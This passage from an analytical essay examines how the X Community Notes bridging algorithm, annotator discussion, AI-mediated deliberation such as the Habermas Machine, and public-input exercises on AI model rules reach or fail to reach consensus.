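Here μ is an overall mean, and the rater term i_u is higher for generous raters. The factors f_u and f_n place raters and notes on a single scale. The algorithm uses no data about anyone's politics. It fits all these numbers together to the whole record of ratings, so raters who like the same notes end up with similar factors. The product f_u × f_n is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of the scale. The note term i_n measures how helpful people find the note beyond what their generosity and their side would predict.

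Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, a paper from November, gives the current conditions for displaying a note. In the main version of the algorithm, i_n must be at least 0.40 and f_n must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note must pass some further checks. (Since late 2025 X has also used a second model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings.)

Suppose that 90 raters have a factor of 1 and ten have a factor of −1, and that μ + i_u is 0.2 for all of them. Everyone on the larger side calls note B helpful and everyone on the smaller side calls it unhelpful. To fit these ratings, the algorithm needs

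0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0,

so i_n is 0.3 and f_n is 0.5. Note A gets "helpful" from 80% of each side and "not helpful" from the rest, so its average rating is 0.8 on both sides. That makes i_n 0.6 and f_n 0.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" from the 90 | 80% | 100% |
| "Helpful" from the ten | 80% | 0% |
| "Helpful" overall | 80% | 90% |
| Note term | 0.6 | 0.3 |
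| Displayed under the majority rule | no | yes |
| Displayed under the bridging rule | yes | no |

B's note term would stay at 0.3 even with another 900 supporters from the larger side. So the ten can block a note that the ninety support, but neither side alone can get a note published.

This calculation leaves out a penalty that pulls the terms towards zero when a note has few ratings. If a note's ratings exceed the rest of the prediction by 0.6 on average, as A's do, Laprevotte's formula puts its term after k ratings at 0.6 × k/(k + 8.97). The term is 0.32 after ten ratings and reaches 0.40 after 18. Many notes never get enough ratings. X publishes only about 9% of all notes, on average 26 hours after the original post.

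Oddly, the penalty also means that a helpful rating can lower a note's score. Suppose the algorithm already predicts 0.7 from a very generous rater, and she rates a note as helpful. Her rating exceeds the prediction by only 0.3, less than the 0.40 the note needs on average, so it can move the note from just above the threshold to below it.

Bridging filters out many errors that come from taking sides, but not errors that both sides share. If a note in 1950 had corrected a post by wrongly stating that human cells contain 48 chromosomes, people of every political view would have found it helpful. The notes do seem fairly accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But the note term measures agreement across the divide, and Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community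 Notes* that there is no independent record of which notes are good.

### Who can overturn a note

Contributors need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to Mohammadi (2026). Bertani and colleagues explain that new contributors start by rating other people's notes, and earn the right to write their own when their ratings match the eventual consensus. This keeps out people who rate carelessly, but it also delays anyone who sees a problem before others do, as it would have delayed the schoolteacher who was the first in her village to call "Hopper" an insult.

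Bertani and colleagues suggest that this incentive may help explain a change in contributors' behaviour. After X introduced bridging, contributors divided less cleanly into two camps, but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Contributors can earn standing more easily by spotting an obvious flaw in a note than by checking that its sources support it. The platform also changed in other ways during the same period, so the new algorithm may not have caused either trend.

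Goyal and colleagues propose tying a rater's influence even more closely to consensus. The current algorithm adjusts for each rater's generosity and side, then counts everyone's rating equally towards the note term. Their method gives more weight to raters whose adjusted ratings track the estimated quality of notes. It needs 26% to 40% fewer ratings to get equally close to the estimate that all the ratings would eventually produce. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it can't distinguish a rater who is often wrong from one who is often right when most people are wrong.

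Some people can't take part. Meta runs a similar programme, and in March 2026 the Oversight Board that reviews its moderation policies advised against introducing notes in crises and long conflicts, where poor internet access or physical danger may prevent some groups from contributing. People on both sides of a war may then appear to agree only because those who would object can't contribute.

A note can give a reason, and Meta requires every note to link to a source, but the formula uses ratings only as numbers. If one rater notices that the source is a parody website, her "not helpful" rating counts no more than one from someone who dislikes the author, unless she persuades others to change their ratings.

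X gave contributors' reasons a more direct role in February 2026 by introducing Collaborative Notes. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reports that an AI model drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest improvements, and the system decides whether a new version is a meaningful improvement. De, Slaughter and colleagues analysed all 19,146 notes produced this way, which had received 211,850 pieces of feedback, about eleven each. The rater who spotted the parody could now get the source replaced even if nobody else had noticed it, but an AI system would decide whether her reason was good enough.

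Consensus that a note is helpful often does not last. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that 30.2% of 43,782 displayed notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Many more people rate a note once X displays it. Contributors who share the note writer's outlook add positive ratings, and those with the opposite outlook add negative ones. The negative ratings seem to account for much of these losses. Notes on health and politics were especially likely to disappear.

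This shows that a consensus on X can be overturned, but a note can lose support without being found wrong. Some of these notes may have been false, and others may have reached more people who disliked them. X also fixes each note's status permanently two weeks after someone writes it, so if evidence that a note was false appears in the third week, further ratings can't remove it. Biologists could still correct the count of 48 chromosomes after accepting it for over thirty years.

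Laprevotte proposes using precedent to publish more notes. A note would qualify if it passed some safeguards and its ratings were at least as strong as those of five earlier published notes on each of eight measures, such as support and opposition on each side. In a test on 857,256 notes, the rule would have added 35,945 to those X published. X sometimes asks users to rate notes it has picked at random. Of such ratings for the added notes, 85.8% were "helpful", close to the 86.5% for notes that X published but the rule would have left out.

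Like Brandom's common-law judge, Laprevotte's rule relies on past decisions. But a judge considers what the earlier cases were about and can argue that one of them was a mistake. The rule compares only the ratings, whatever the earlier notes were about, so a false note that fooled both sides would help later notes qualify.

### Annotators who talk to each other

Discussion lets annotators ask, as the judge does, whether an earlier judgement was a mistake. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts separately checked whether texts contained contradictions, then discussed the examples they disagreed on and reached agreement on nearly all of them. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent".

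In each dispute, one expert had found a contradiction and the other had not. That imbalance probably arose because one expert could usually point to a contradiction that the other had missed. If the more stubborn expert had won each time, and stubbornness were unrelated to the answer, the changes should have gone each way about equally often. Still, the experts' final labels were themselves the standard of accuracy, so there is no independent evidence that they were right.

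People can disagree even when neither has missed anything. In *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), two annotators judged whether an existing note would also apply to a new post, and differed on 48 of 186 cases. They attributed 13 of these differences to reading or attention errors. In another 14, they disagreed about whether the post made a factual claim or only expressed something like an opinion or a guess. The other 21 involved ambiguity, background knowledge or different interpretations. Discussion resolved all 48, though probably in different ways. An annotator who overlooked a word can discover her mistake, but two annotators who disagree about what counts as an opinion may only be agreeing on a convention for the rest of the job.

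When a problem has a demonstrably correct answer, discussion can help a great deal. In 1998 the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle that most people get wrong. Of the students working alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Moshman and Geil concluded that the groups had done better by reasoning together, not through imitation or peer pressure.

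People sometimes give in, though. In the 1950s Solomon Asch had volunteers compare the lengths of lines after a roomful of actors all gave the same wrong answer. The volunteers repeated it about a third of the time, but far less often when one actor gave the right answer. The woman who stood alone against four others over a cruel nickname was in the harder position of having no ally, and unlike the students with the puzzle, she had no proof to show the others.

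A final label doesn't show whether somebody changed her mind or merely stopped arguing. It would help to keep everyone's first label and reasons, and to ask each person again in private a few weeks later. If the dissenter still agrees with the others then, they have probably persuaded her. People may also benefit from a discussion that leaves their labels unchanged. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) reports that working together helped annotators in a hate speech project understand one another's perspectives.

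### The Habermas Machine

Face-to-face discussion is slow and difficult to organise for thousands of people. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an AI mediator they named after Jürgen Habermas. In the study, 5,734 people in Britain worked in small groups on political questions, and each person began by writing down an opinion.

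*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains that the machine combines two models. A language model drafts group statements from the opinions, and a reward model predicts how far the participants would endorse each draft. Participants then criticise a draft, and the machine revises it in response. More than 56% preferred its statements to those of human mediators, where 50% would have meant no preference. The revised statements also included points from dissenters instead of only restating the majority's view.

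*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes the design of a virtual citizens' assembly in which Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise. An organisation that specialises in selecting citizens by lot recruited a representative sample of the British population. Groups of four or five people discussed nine potentially divisive public policy questions. The machine drafted four statements for each question, and a round took about 15 minutes.

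Everyone in a group could criticize a draft, and their criticism could change the next one. This is an advance on a reward model that learns only which of two answers people prefer. But the participants addressed their criticisms to the machine, so they did not have to answer one another. Habermas, after whom the machine is named, had made the same complaint about Brandom's scorekeepers.

A statement that everyone endorses may also avoid the question. The five people who split over a remark could probably all accept "jokes about someone's appearance can hurt, even among friends", but they would still disagree about whether this remark was an insult. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) also notes that the machine doesn't supply information to participants. If everyone in a group shared a false belief about a policy, nothing in the procedure would reveal it.

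Critics have since questioned whether such a system should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a 2025 argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues have moved somewhat closer to this view. Their *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that common ground can include a clear account of what a group still disputes, in the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". The women's shelter could have sent its funder a statement like that, giving both the residents' and the staff's definitions of success.

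People still have to read the statements, write replies and come back as the discussion develops, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This saves time but makes it harder to tell who has been persuaded. If Ruth's representative gives up a claim after hearing a good objection, Ruth may still believe the claim and never have heard the objection.

### Public input on a model's rules

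AI companies have also asked the public what rules their models should follow. In an early example, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers trained one model on principles gathered from a representative sample of American adults and another on Anthropic's standard principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test and did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

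OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise on the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at five to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

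The participants never had to read the Spec. Researchers and AI models turned the participants' rankings and explanations into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It had reason not to simply follow the rankings, since someone judging a single political message, for instance, may not consider what would happen if a model wrote millions of them.

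The participants' reasons did influence the outcome, because OpenAI used their written explanations to check whether a proposed rule matched what they had meant. But it did not show them the final proposals, so anyone whose explanation the researchers had misunderstood had no chance to say so. Nor could participants reply to the company's reasons for rejecting a change. In a sense, then, only OpenAI could keep score on the other party within the exercise.

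*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) includes more of these participants' responses. Besides ranking answers, they rated six criteria for a good answer to each request on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The full dataset has around 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, including ones that conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four criteria per request, chosen for being highly rated and compatible with one another.

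One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full list, one criterion opposes adding religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another favours explaining the Islamic context. The short list includes neither, so a reader would not know that anyone had disagreed about religion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short list often reflects the dominant views among participants.

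In a follow-up study, the short list predicted which of two answers the crowd as a whole ranked higher 76% of the time, and the full list 75%. Leaving out the conflicts therefore did not reduce accuracy. But accuracy was measured against the combined ranking, so it would hardly fall if a minority's reasons were lost. Participants also never saw the criteria others had added. Someone who wanted no religious commentary might have accepted a sentence of Islamic context if she had read why another person thought it necessary.

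*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes to record such conflicts in the rules themselves. Citizens would draft, test and revise a model's constitution over time, and mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A good objection could make a settled provision contested again, so the proposal, unlike a note's status on X, allows for a consensus being wrong. So far the evidence comes only from simulations, in which the process withstood bad faith from half of the citizens as long as three-quarters of those in the deliberating body meant well. The simulations also can't show what a model should do when a user's question falls under a contested provision. A model could explain the disagreement to someone who asks whether a remark is an insult, but a model that filters comments has to either hide the remark or leave it up.
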